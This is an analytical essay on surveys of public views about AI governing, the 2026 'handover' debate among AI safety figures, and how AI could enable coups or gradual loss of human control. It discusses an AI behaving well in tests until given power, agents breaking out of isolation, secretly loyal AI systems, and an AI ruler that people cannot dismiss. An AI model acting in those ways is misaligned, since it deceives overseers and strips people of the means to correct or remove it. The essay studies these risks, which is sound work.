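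Some support for AI may still be a protest against the government in power. Right-leaning Britons, surveyed under a Labour government, were slightly more favourable to AI than left-leaning ones, and in Israel opponents of the government were also more favourable. But the British difference remained after Pickering and colleagues allowed for trust in government, and they suggest instead that British conservatives associate AI with economic growth. Distrust can explain why people rank a chatbot above a politician, but these surveys give no evidence that it makes many of them want a chatbot to govern them.

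### A tool or a ruler

The same people answer very differently about AI as a tool and AI as a ruler, which explains more of the clash. In Round 9 of the Global Dialogues, participants considered several jobs an AI could do when a community makes decisions.

| What the AI would do | Response in Round 9 |
|---|---|
| Send a personalised report on how a decision would affect the household | 77.2% would be more likely to take part |
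| Help people understand the issues while they decide | 49.7% chose this as the best way to handle decisions |
| Represent a person's arguments | 26.6% would allow it |
| Find common ground that becomes the basis for new rules | 13.5% would do this |
| Attend a meeting in a person's place | 9.5% would be comfortable |
| Decide on people's behalf | 3.7% chose this as the best way to handle decisions |

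These answers come from different questions, so small differences between the rows mean little. The 49.7% and 3.7% can be compared directly, because both come from one question with several options. Another option was a human who decides on people's behalf, which 8.4% chose. Participants mostly wanted to decide for themselves, and more than twice as many chose a human to decide for them as chose an AI.

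Although 36.6% of respondents agreed that AI could decide better than their representatives, only 3.7% wanted it to decide. At most, then, about a tenth of those who thought AI could decide better wanted it to. For the rest, better decisions were not a sufficient reason to let AI decide. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed with one explanation, that humans should decide because "we humans are the ones affected".

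The 3.7% counts only people whose first choice was an AI ruler, not everyone who would tolerate one. Another question asked participants to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, and 65.8% said it should still never decide the rules that everyone lives under. About a third did not rule it out, though some of them may have been unsure or had conditions in mind. The 1,103 participants can therefore appear almost unanimously against government by AI or fairly open to it, depending on which figure a journalist reports.

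Pickering and colleagues found the same preference for AI as a tool in a very different sample, though it was much stronger in Britain than in Japan. Britons rated AI that helps parliamentarians 0.72 points higher than AI that replaces them, while the difference in Japan was 0.27. British graduates were more supportive than other Britons of AI helping parliamentarians, but not of AI replacing them. Japanese respondents' opinions of AI in politics seem to have depended less on which role it would have.

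### Who answers the surveys

The Collective Intelligence Project describes its 2025 participants as a representative sample of the globe, but says Round 9 is "not a nationally representative opinion poll". It recruits participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They need reliable internet access, and 67% of those in Round 9 were under 35. Young people were also more favourable to AI in parliament in IE University's 2021 survey, where over 60% of Europeans aged 25 to 34 supported it and most of those over 55 opposed it.

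American surveys with a wider range of ages find much less trust than the Global Dialogues, which found that 55% of people trusted AI chatbots. When YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 US adult citizens in the spring, 23% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, and 32% trusted it to make unbiased ones. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that 28.9% of Americans thought generative AI could act in the public's best interest, and 22.3% thought it could make the right decisions without human supervision. The questions and the countries differ. A global survey includes many people from countries more enthusiastic about AI than the United States, so 58% of its participants and 59% of Blue Rose's could both be answering honestly about the same technology.

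Sampling does not explain the refusals, though. Haesevoets and colleagues also recruited through Prolific, and their participants wanted politicians to outweigh AI. Pickering and colleagues used a British panel from YouGov, which also works online, and Blue Rose Research (2026) used online panels for its earlier surveys. The clearest case is Round 9, whose participants were young, urban and frequent internet users. Such a group ought to be unusually friendly to AI, yet almost all of them preferred something other than an AI that decides for them.

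British opinion would still look hostile in a sample of young people, though less so, because age has only a small effect. In the British data, support for replacing politicians fell by roughly 0.01 points with each year of age. A 25-year-old would therefore score about a quarter of a point above an average Briton of 50, or around 1.65 on a scale from 1 to 5.

### How real the scenario feels

In 2019, survey respondents had to imagine an AI that ran the country and could picture it as wise and neutral, whereas respondents today can draw on their experience of chatbots that make mistakes. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a Swiss study, suggests that this difference affects their answers. It compares two representative surveys of about 1,500 people each, one from before ChatGPT's launch and one from after. Acceptance of AI in decisions that affect people's lives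 fell between the two, and demand for human oversight rose. Other things also changed in that time, so ChatGPT may not be the only cause. Even so, IE University's figures are poor evidence of what Europeans think now.

Wider use of AI has not made Americans willing to put it in charge either. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, but that they were far less comfortable with AI that makes decisions about them.

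Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv tested whether working under an AI changes people's views on using AI in public policy. They hired more than 1,500 workers for paid tasks, randomly assigned each to a human manager or an algorithmic "AI boss", and asked for their views weeks later. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI probably already liked it. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) reports that working under the AI changed people's views very little, while factual information about the technology changed them significantly. But an AI boss that hands out small online jobs has little in common with a government, and workers who dislike it can quit.

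The findings on information suggest that opinions about AI in government can change. People who have barely considered the subject may answer differently after a public campaign for or against it, and a government that wanted to introduce such a system would be well placed to run such a campaign.

Blue Rose described futures that AI companies hope for, and Teslo concludes that Americans are rejecting "AI gone right". That may be true of work, where 65% opposed a world without it and only 20% welcomed one. It is less certain for government, because respondents who read about a well-run AI future may not have believed it would be well run, and so rejected the version they expected. Wording could add to the problem in Britain and Japan, where "AI or robots" may have made some people picture physical robots in parliament. Actual AI candidates are a more realistic test, and Gudiño and colleagues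 note that they have received more media attention than votes.

### Trust in a chatbot and consent to its rule

In the Global Dialogues, respondents trust family doctors more than chatbots, and chatbots more than elected representatives. This ranking does not show that people want chatbots to govern them, any more than it shows that they want doctors to. Patients can ignore a doctor's advice or get a second opinion, and users can ignore a chatbot's answer. A government's decisions bind even people who disagree with them, and citizens ruled by an AI would lose their usual remedy of voting the decision-maker out.

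A question about trust in a chatbot also leaves out who controls it. While 55% of respondents trusted chatbots, only about 34% trusted the companies that make them. People can judge the two separately as long as a chatbot only gives advice. If it governed, its makers could change its decisions by retraining it, so people who thought they were accepting rule by an AI might also be ruled by the company. None of the surveys behind the headline figures asked people whether they would accept both together.

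People who agree to use AI as a tool can also end up with something closer to rule by AI without being asked again. Gur and colleagues describe a Polish system that recommends how to allocate resources to get more people into work. Clerks are supposed to review each recommendation, but they question fewer than 1 in 100. Formally, this is the arrangement most people in these surveys prefer, in which AI advises and a human decides, but in practice the AI makes nearly all the decisions. Researchers can't distinguish between these two situations by asking only whether a human should have the final say.

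## The argument over handing government to an AI

Few people in these surveys want an AI to govern them, but some people who build AI or work on its safety expect it to happen, and some would welcome it. In autumn 2026 they argued in public about a *handover*, in which humanity would deliberately give control of its future to AI. Critics call supporters "handoverists".

Much of the argument concerned "Against Against Handover", an essay Scott Alexander published in October on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*, a series of newsletter posts on the dispute, that Alexander distinguishes *successionism* from *handoverism*. Successionism is the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even if human interests suffer. Handoverism puts human interests first, but holds that giving aligned AIs control may be the best way to serve those interests. Alexander thinks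 almost everyone in AI safety rejects successionism, and he finds handoverism plausible.

Alexander's argument holds only if the AI reliably serves the interests of people in general, including those who have no influence over the company that built it. An AI aligned only with its owner's wishes would not meet this condition.

### How many people in AI hold this view

The available estimates come from conversations, not surveys. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, put the share at 30–40% of the AI safety community outside the AI companies, and higher among people in core roles inside them, according to Parekh. She had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before she published *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) on 11 November. Her figures are her impression of a few social circles and don't cover AI researchers in general, most of whom don't work on safety.

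Her estimate also counts people who hold "some version" of the view, including some who don't want a handover but are resigned to one. One man who builds AI at a large company told Teslo that he didn't prefer rule by a benevolent AI but saw no alternative once superintelligence existed. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites the same 30–40% as the share that "supports" handover, which counts people like the man Teslo spoke to as supporters.

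*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), a report from the news site Axios, cites unnamed people familiar with discussions at Anthropic. They described a consensus among some employees there that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told Axios that the view that this will happen is "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, but that only some who hold it think it is good. The view is probably common among people who work on AI safety, but how many of them want an AI ruler is unknown.

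### The case for an AI ruler

The case for handing government to an AI starts from the services governments provide, such as running courts, inspecting food, responding to epidemics and keeping roads safe. If the state is a service provider, it may automate a service once a machine does it better, just as a bank may replace a cashier with a cash machine. People can accept this argument without disliking democracy. If a health ministry run by humans let thousands of people die each year whom an AI would have saved, anyone who wanted to keep the humans in charge would owe those people a justification.

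Supporters often compare government to driving. They argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less or not at all. Mills reports that they extend this reasoning to AI that can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, and conclude that refusing to hand over control to it would be irrational, and perhaps unethical.

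The comparison leaves out the passenger, who still chooses where the car goes. Engineers can show that one driver is better than another because nearly everyone agrees that crashes are bad. Governments spend much of their time on questions that have no agreed measure, such as how much to tax the young to pay for the old. An AI can't answer these better than a parliament until somebody has settled what "better" means, and settling that is a large part of governing. Even if a superintelligence were also better at working out what people want, as a supporter could argue, it couldn't satisfy everyone when people want opposite things.

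Customers can also leave a service provider. A passenger who distrusts one company's cars can use another's or take a train, and a regulator can order a recall. The service argument is therefore most convincing for an AI that people could replace. Alexander's five versions of handover differ greatly in how replaceable the AI would be.

### Alexander's five versions

Parekh places the versions on a scale from today's human control, through Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels and Night Watchman, to God.

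The name *Kemalist AI* refers to the ideology of Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, who founded the Turkish republic. Turkey's army long saw itself as the guardian of his constitutional order, and it overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980 before returning power to civilians. An AI on that model would leave ordinary decisions to elected humans and step in when it judged they had broken the basic rules. Voters could replace the government but not the AI. Atatürk ruled through a single party, so the name would also suit an AI that governed until it decided a country was ready for democracy.

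In the last part of the series, Parekh describes *President Claude*, an aligned AI that wins an election. Claude is Anthropic's AI model. People would have chosen the AI to make the decisions a president makes. If it had to stand for re-election after a fixed term, they could take power back by voting for someone else.

In the *Parliament of Angels*, every person has an AI representative that votes as that person would after studying the issue for thousands of hours. Parekh argues that this keeps the people in charge, since each AI acts for one of them. But people stay in charge only if they can overrule or dismiss their representatives. Suppose a woman opposes a fuel tax and her representative votes for it, predicting that she would change her mind after enough study. If she can override the vote, the parliament goes back to counting the opinions people hold now. If she can't, the AI's prediction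 overrides her own opinion. Matthew made the same complaint about Multivac in Asimov's "Franchise".

In political philosophy, a *night-watchman* state protects people from violence, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does little else. An AI in this role would leave most of life to human decisions. But it would also control the means of force, so it would be hard to remove despite its limited duties, because people who wanted to dismiss it would need the country's only police force to stand aside.

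Teslo thinks Alexander favours the *God* version. If people built a godlike AI and were convinced it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. They could ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit", and it would then decide everything, including whether humans get any power back.

The main difficulty with this last version is establishing that the AI is benevolent, which Teslo doubts anyone could ever do. The AI might behave well in tests, but a hostile AI seeking power would also have reason to do so until it was given control. Recent experience is also discouraging, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated and were far less capable than a godlike AI.

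### Self-determination and striving

Teslo makes two objections that need different answers. She asks what part the consent of most of humanity would play, and what democracy could mean once an AI sets the direction of a civilisation. She also thinks the promised utopia looks closer to a dystopia. People would be comfortably looked after, but supporters have no satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another.

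A vote could partly answer the question about consent. President Claude would have one, and a country could hold a referendum on God. But a referendum that transferred power permanently would bind the people who voted against it and everyone born later. Ordinary elections bind losers too, but those losers can campaign to reverse the result. Even a unanimous vote wouldn't answer her second objection, because people can freely choose a life that turns out to be empty.

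Jack Despain Zhou is more concerned with what people become when they no longer have to do things for themselves. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Despain Zhou, 2026), he declares that he does not consent and argues that the only future worth building is one that lets people perfect themselves. One of his examples is a friend who asked Claude to improve a speedrun (an attempt to finish a video game as fast as possible) in which software enters the moves. The friend had never done a speedrun of that game, yet within days he had a world record. He never developed the skill that used to be necessary, and Despain Zhou fears a whole civilisation that gets its results this way.

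John Stuart Mill raised this worry in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He argued that even an all-knowing, well-meaning despot would be bad for a people, because those who have no part in public decisions stop developing the abilities that such decisions require. A supporter of handover could answer that a wise AI would leave people plenty to do, such as raising children, making art and running their own towns. But they would do these things with the AI's permission. The speedrun also shows that much of this loss could happen without an AI ruler. Citizens could let AI do whatever they find difficult even if every politician stayed in office, so rejecting a handover would not be enough to prevent what Despain Zhou fears.

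His other argument is that every person, group and AI is a coalition of competing wills, so nobody has one settled will that a machine could carry out for them. He thinks conflict between these wills is often productive, and that no settlement lets everyone win. A permanent peace would therefore create permanent losers, who would be right to reject it. He concludes that no single force can be trusted with authority over everyone.

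The disagreement alone doesn't count against an AI ruler in particular, because human governments also disappoint a large part of the population. But people who lose an election get another chance in a few years, and so would people who voted against President Claude. Under God, the losers would be permanent unless they could persuade the AI.

### A ruler that nobody can dismiss

An old objection to benevolent dictatorship is that nobody can make the dictator stay benevolent. A king may treat his subjects well for thirty years, but their safety depends throughout on his goodwill, and they have no recourse if he changes his mind.

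Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applied this kind of reasoning to AI in a post on 25 November. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he compared handover to the familiar case for autocracy and wrote that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency. He added that the argument against autocracy applied word for word to government by AI, according to *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

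An AI ruler could be better than a human dictator in some ways and worse in others. It might not grow paranoid with age or favour its relatives, and engineers could at least try to examine its values before giving it power. But it would not die, as Musk pointed out when he warned of an immortal dictator. A human dictator also needs soldiers and clerks, who sometimes refuse orders. Their refusal could not stop an AI that did their work itself.

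Supporters can reply that a truly aligned AI would step down when people asked it to, and perhaps it would. But if people can remove a ruler only with the ruler's consent, they have no protection once the ruler stops caring what they want. Presidents who lose elections usually leave both because they accept the rules and because judges, generals and officials would stop obeying them if they stayed. To have the same protection against an AI, people would need a way to remove it that the AI did not control.

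Even a small risk that a ruler will turn against the people it governs makes it important that they can remove it. If the risk is 1 in 1,000 each year, the chance that this happens at least once is about 10% over a century and 39% over 500 years. Each failure would last at most five years if people could reliably dismiss the ruler within that time, but the first could last forever if they couldn't.

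A supporter could fairly object that human governments turn on their people more often than once in a thousand years. That is a good reason to try an AI government, but not to make it permanent, because people would benefit from its lower risk even if they kept the power to remove it. The supporter could also deny that a fully aligned AI carries any yearly risk, because it would protect its own values from changing. All the risk would then lie in the decision to install it. If the engineers were 99% sure that they had got it right, there would still be a 1% chance of permanent misrule, and people could not undo the mistake after discovering it.

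The claim that an AI makes better decisions can justify using it, and might justify electing it for a term, but it can't justify giving it power that nobody can withdraw. Evidence of good decisions comes from past conditions, while a permanent transfer of power also covers all future ones. People who can still remove their ruler can act on new evidence or on a change in what they want from government.

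By this standard, God fails. President Claude and the Parliament of Angels could pass, depending on the details, and a Kemalist guardian or a night watchman could pass only if humans kept some independent way to switch it off. A constitutional clause would not be enough to make any of them reversible. After twenty years of President Claude, voters might still have the legal right to remove it but little practical ability to do so, because no human knew how to run the treasury or because the AI campaigned so persuasively that no rival had a chance.

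### Whether anything else would last

The one serious argument for accepting even an irreversible handover is that everything else might be worse. The AI builder who spoke to Teslo thought superintelligence could no longer be stopped, and that a benevolent ruler was much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. He did not claim that rule by AI was legitimate.

The argument depends on competition. A company that lets AI make its decisions may outperform one that waits for humans to approve each step, and the same could be true of armies and governments. Those who insist on human control would then lose ground. The pseudonymous OpenAI employee roon has observed that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goal. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this observation in *Being Against Handoverism* and writes that, as far as he can tell, every alternative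 to handover either involves something worse or is too unstable to last.

Mowshowitz discusses one alternative from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants humans to remain in control by using AI to monitor other AI. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz praises the proposal but points out that it would need a limit on how fast AI advances, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Barak expects that people would quickly lose control without such a limit.

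Mowshowitz therefore concludes that not building superintelligent AI is the only less bad alternative to handover he knows of, though he says it would be very good if someone found a better one. His conclusion has the advantage of rejecting the choice between a benevolent ruler and death that the AI builder offered Teslo, because both outcomes assume that somebody builds a superintelligence.

Not building it would also require cooperation that might break down. Any country or company that continued in secret could gain an enormous advantage, so governments would have to check on one another. But they would be restraining companies and other governments rather than machines far more intelligent than themselves. *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community, tries to combine restraint with a later handover. According to Parekh, it centres on an agreement between the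 United States and China to avoid a reckless race, with a pause around 2035. Teslo considers it the most concrete account of handover. The pause suggests that even people who plan for a handover think a hurried one would be dangerous.

Ball questions whether the outcome is inevitable. In a lecture at Harvard in October, he described a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will take increasing control of companies and governing bodies. He argued that people share this view because they feel the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He said that someone who held this view five or ten years ago, if told what today's AI can do, would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is now, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

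This is good evidence that people in AI have overestimated how quickly it displaces workers. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because employers may still need people for what today's AI does badly, and a superintelligence might do few things badly. Ball admitted that he could be wrong. He said that if companies run by AI began to beat those run by humans, many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned.

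### Amodei's denial and OpenAI's position

Amodei's post of 25 November was a reply to Mills. She had reported that morning that rival executives were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. She also cited an old company slide that described Anthropic's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". A spokesperson told her that Amodei had often called for human control of AI and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

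Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that AI should be subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (quoted by Castro). But The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks on the subject.

Mills had listed several of those remarks. In February, Amodei told *The New York Times* that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". The same month, he told CBS that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if its adversaries deployed them first. His 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in humans. He has also said that in many cases people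 should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Readers who know his work disagree about whether to believe the denial. Mowshowitz finds it consistent with Amodei's other public statements. He traces the slide to a 2023 presentation that he doubts the company fully approved, and adds that Amodei was not the speaker. Williams doesn't believe the denial. He argues that one can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from much more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. According to Parekh, co-founder Tom Brown said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff".

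The two sides are partly using different definitions. Mills wrote about surrendering *some* decision-making power, which, as Mowshowitz objects, people already do whenever they let an AI write software. Williams defines handover as giving an all-powerful AI ultimate control over humanity's future. The remarks Mills collected show that Amodei accepts handover in her sense, but they don't show that he accepts it in Williams's. An AI that makes emergency medical decisions is not a government, and humans could take the job away from it. The imagined economy comes closest, because deciding who gets what is one of a government's main jobs, but Amodei presented it as a possibility, not a plan. Brown's remark is also weaker evidence than it seems, since people can expect a handoff without favouring it.

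OpenAI's leaders have rejected handover in plainer terms. Castro reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the United Nations Security Council in September that powerful AI should remain under human control, and in November called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". Ball went further and said he despised the silent consensus, but he notes in *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay based on his lecture, that his views are not necessarily those of OpenAI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, has also written that people should not accept a handover.

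These companies compete with Anthropic, and handover is unpopular, so their leaders have a commercial reason to associate a rival with it. Amodei accused unnamed competitors of doing this, writing that they talk about human control while selling products that automate work much as Anthropic's do. He also has a commercial reason to deny the association. A company's plans for when its AI becomes too capable to supervise would be better evidence than its chief executive's statements, but Mowshowitz thinks neither Anthropic nor its rivals have a good plan. He writes that most AI leaders know handover is deeply unwanted but have no better solution and fall back on vague talk of doing something democratic.

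Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for the attempt to build machines that replace people, and that nobody would if asked. He therefore thinks Amodei's appeal to democratic government conflicts with what Anthropic does every day. The objection applies equally to OpenAI and Meta. Voters have rarely been asked to approve a new technology in advance, but few developers have warned, as AI developers have, that their own technology might end human control. If those warnings are right, the decision to build superintelligence could settle who governs, and later elections would come too late to change that.

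### Doing tasks and governing

Amodei opposes letting an AI govern society but expects great benefits from AI that completes a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He suggests a limit on one such task, building the next generation of AI, because systems that improved themselves with little supervision could advance faster than people could control or adapt to, Castro reports. Anthropic's position is that it would not be safe for Claude to build the company's next frontier model without meaningful human oversight and understanding, according to 凤凰网. But Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September and is speeding up the development of its successor, The Straits Times notes.

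The distinction is clear for a single task, but less clear when AI does many of the tasks that make up governing. Suppose one AI forecasts tax revenue, another drafts the budget, a third checks it for errors and a fourth explains it to members of parliament, who approve it. No one has handed over government, and each step could be justified by showing that the AI does it better. But if the members can't understand the budget without the AI's explanation, they have little basis for rejecting it. In comments quoted by Castro, Harari described a similar fear that within five to twenty years, people may no longer understand the financial and political systems that shape their lives.

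Power that passed to AI in this way would be hard to take back, partly because nobody would have made a single decision to give it away. In Alexander's versions, people at least have a moment when they can refuse, such as the election that President Claude must win. A gradual transfer has no such moment unless somebody measures how far it has gone. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research wants AI companies to report to governments how much of their own research and development they have automated. Governments could publish similar figures about themselves, including how often officials reject what an AI recommends. In the Polish employment system, that figure would have shown how little the clerks were deciding.

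## The argument that AI would let a few people rule

Alexander and his critics disagree about giving power to an AI. Other researchers worry about what would happen if humans kept control of AI but only a few people held that control. They start from the fact that dictators can't rule alone. Dictators need people to arrest opponents, collect taxes, run power stations and guard the palace, and any of these people can refuse, stall or change sides. If AI did their work and never refused, a ruler would no longer need their agreement.

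### The people a ruler depends on

Political scientists describe this dependence with *selectorate theory*, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in a 2003 book. Rulers stay in office by satisfying a *winning coalition*, the supporters they can't do without. These supporters come from a larger *selectorate*, everyone with some say in choosing the ruler. The winning coalition may be a few dozen officers in a military dictatorship, while in a democracy it is roughly as many voters as it takes to win an election.

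The size of the coalition determines the cheapest way to keep it happy. A ruler with $1 billion to spend on staying in power could give 100 generals $10 million each, which buys a lot of loyalty. Split among 10 million voters, the same money comes to only $100 each, so the ruler does better to spend it on roads and hospitals that everyone can use. According to the theory, how well rulers treat a population therefore depends mostly on how many people they have to satisfy, and much less on their character, so rulers who needed nobody's support would have no such reason to provide anything.

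A dictator also depends on people outside the coalition. No single police officer is essential, but a dictator is in serious trouble if the whole force stays at home. As *extreme power concentration a map and research directions* points out, rulers have historically needed soldiers, who could refuse an order, and officials, who could carry it out slowly. AI agents could be far more loyal.

Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, describes a problem dictators face in relying on people. Successful generals are also the most able to lead a coup, so dictators have tended to choose loyal subordinates over capable ones, and their governments make poor decisions and handle crises badly as a result. AI that was both loyal and competent would free them from this choice.

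An invented example shows how much the number of people needed matters. A president wants to cancel an election and needs ten people to go along with it. Each has an independent 80% chance of agreeing, so the chance that all ten agree is about 11% (0.8¹⁰). If AI takes over the work of eight of them, the president needs only two people, and the chance rises to 64%.

The example assumes that a single refusal is enough to stop the president. If the president needed only eight of the ten people to agree, the chance of success without AI would already be about 68%. The example also assumes that people don't influence one another. If everyone copied the first person asked, all ten would agree 80% of the time. And the two people AI can't replace may be harder to persuade than the other eight. If each of them agreed only a third of the time, the president's chance would be back at 11%. So AI helps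 a would-be autocrat most when it replaces people whose refusal would have stopped the plan, and when those who remain are no more reluctant than the people it replaced.

A smaller coalition could also make a regime last longer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that rulers can never be sure human supporters will stay loyal, but could much more easily make AI supporters permanently loyal. A regime that depended on very few people could then keep the same values for an extremely long time.

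### Seizing power with AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar applied this reasoning to coups in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report published by the research organisation Forethought in April 2025. They argue that once AI is more capable than people at most things, a very small group or even one person could seize a state, including an established democracy. Davidson discusses the report in the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

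They identify three risk factors. One is *singular loyalty*. Political or military leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey them instead of the law. If every unit of an automated army obeyed the president, nobody would be left to object to an illegal order.

Another is *secret loyalty*. AI developers could build systems that appear to serve a customer, such as an army, but secretly serve someone else. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar compares these systems to human spies. She thinks outsiders might find them very hard to detect, especially if one company had much better AI than everyone else.

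The last is *exclusive access*. A few people in a company or a government could have AI with abilities in strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons development that nobody else could match. They might use it to gain power step by step, and would need a coup only at the end, if at all.

The main concern under singular loyalty is heads of government and senior officers, because others already have to follow their orders. Under secret loyalty, it is the heads of AI companies, because their staff train the systems. Exclusive access could help any of these leaders.

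Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that AI developers adopt and enforce rules against using AI for a coup, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several independent groups. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers. Most of these measures would make a coup depend again on people who could refuse to help. For example, if an army's AI came from three independent companies, a plotter in one of them would still have to win over or overcome the other two.

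Many of the safeguards would be controlled by people who might abuse them. Hadshar acknowledges that stricter government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. AI that obeyed the law would resist a president who broke it, but a president whose party had a large enough majority could change the law instead. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* describes the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War as a warning shot for the risk of power concentration. People can read the dispute as a warning about the government or about AI companies, depending on which they fear.

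Coups almost never happen in mature democracies today, as Hadshar notes, so any estimate of how much AI would raise the risk is an extrapolation. The risk also depends on decisions that armed forces have yet to make. Hadshar hopes they will be cautious with autonomous systems, but fears that rivalry between great powers could make them rush. A would-be autocrat might not need to automate the whole army, since in several past coups a few battalions were enough because they persuaded other forces not to intervene.

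### An estimate of 23%

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post of 26 November, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

The 23% figure applies only if both conditions are met. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of that should put the risk from these routes at about 12%. The alignment condition also excludes futures in which AI itself takes over.

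The outcome is also much more extreme than a dictatorship. A president who used AI to abolish elections in one country would not count if other governments kept their independence. The chance that AI helps at least one autocrat take or keep power could therefore be far higher than 23%, and nonplus's figure can't be used to estimate it.

Most of the risk involves a head of government. In the two most likely routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or a democratic leader joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total risk. nonplus considers these less likely mainly because the company's government would probably notice the company's growing power and could step in.

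The numbers are personal judgements. According to nonplus, the numbers combine "gut estimates" with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a forecast into steps helps keep it consistent, but it adds no evidence that any of the steps will happen. Small changes in the guesses also change the result a lot. If a route has three necessary steps, giving each a 60% chance puts the whole route at 22%. At 50% each, the result is 13%, and at 70% it is 34%.

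The ranking of the routes deserves more confidence than the 23% because readers can check that governments, unlike companies, have armies and police, and the ranking depends on that. But it isn't independent support for *AI-Enabled Coups*, because Forethought published that report and also carried nonplus's post in its newsletter.

### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future even if nobody tried to take it from them. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well today largely because these systems need people to function.

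Their clearest example is the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and around 60% of output has gone to pay for labour for over a century. People earn money by doing work that others want done, and they influence what companies produce by spending it. Farmers, transport workers and baristas supply coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers can pay because they work too. If AI did the work, most of this money would no longer go to workers, and companies would have less reason to produce what workers want.

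Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between the influence people exert on purpose, such as by voting or boycotting a company, and the influence they have because others need their work. A strike depends on both, since workers choose to stop working, but this hurts an employer only if it can't replace them.

Governments that rely on taxing people's work need a population healthy and educated enough to earn a living. If they relied on taxing AI profits instead, they would have little incentive to keep their citizens represented. In selectorate theory's terms, they would have fewer people to satisfy.

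Oil-rich countries are a partial comparison. The Saudi government has long funded itself without taxing its citizens' wages, and it gives them little say in how they are governed. Yet Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government's income no longer depends mainly on its people. But Norway still needs Norwegians to serve as police officers, soldiers and officials, and sufficiently capable AI could end that dependence too.

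People might not stop the process even if they noticed it, because the pressures reinforce one another. Companies that gain business by letting AI make decisions can use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people.

Rising prosperity could also hide people's loss of power. In what Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*, people might be richer than they are today but control a shrinking share of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, they would struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI systems outcompeted them for land and energy.

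Kulveit and colleagues think much of the power could pass to AI systems that work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise. They therefore do not conclude that a small group would necessarily rule, since the systems' owners would in that case lose control too.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses a formal model to connect rule by a few with this later loss of control. If a small elite controls what an AI depends on, such as computing power and its supply chain, then in the model the elite stays better off than it was before AI until the AI is nearly independent. This is true even if the AI is not aligned with the elite's interests. The rest of the population has no such leverage. Rule by a few could therefore be a stage on the way to rule by AI, and members of the elite who felt secure might be wrong. These results depend on the model's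 assumptions about bargaining, and the model does not show how likely those assumptions are to hold.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped when AI could do half of all office work, the people who did the other half would still have some leverage, because they could go on strike.

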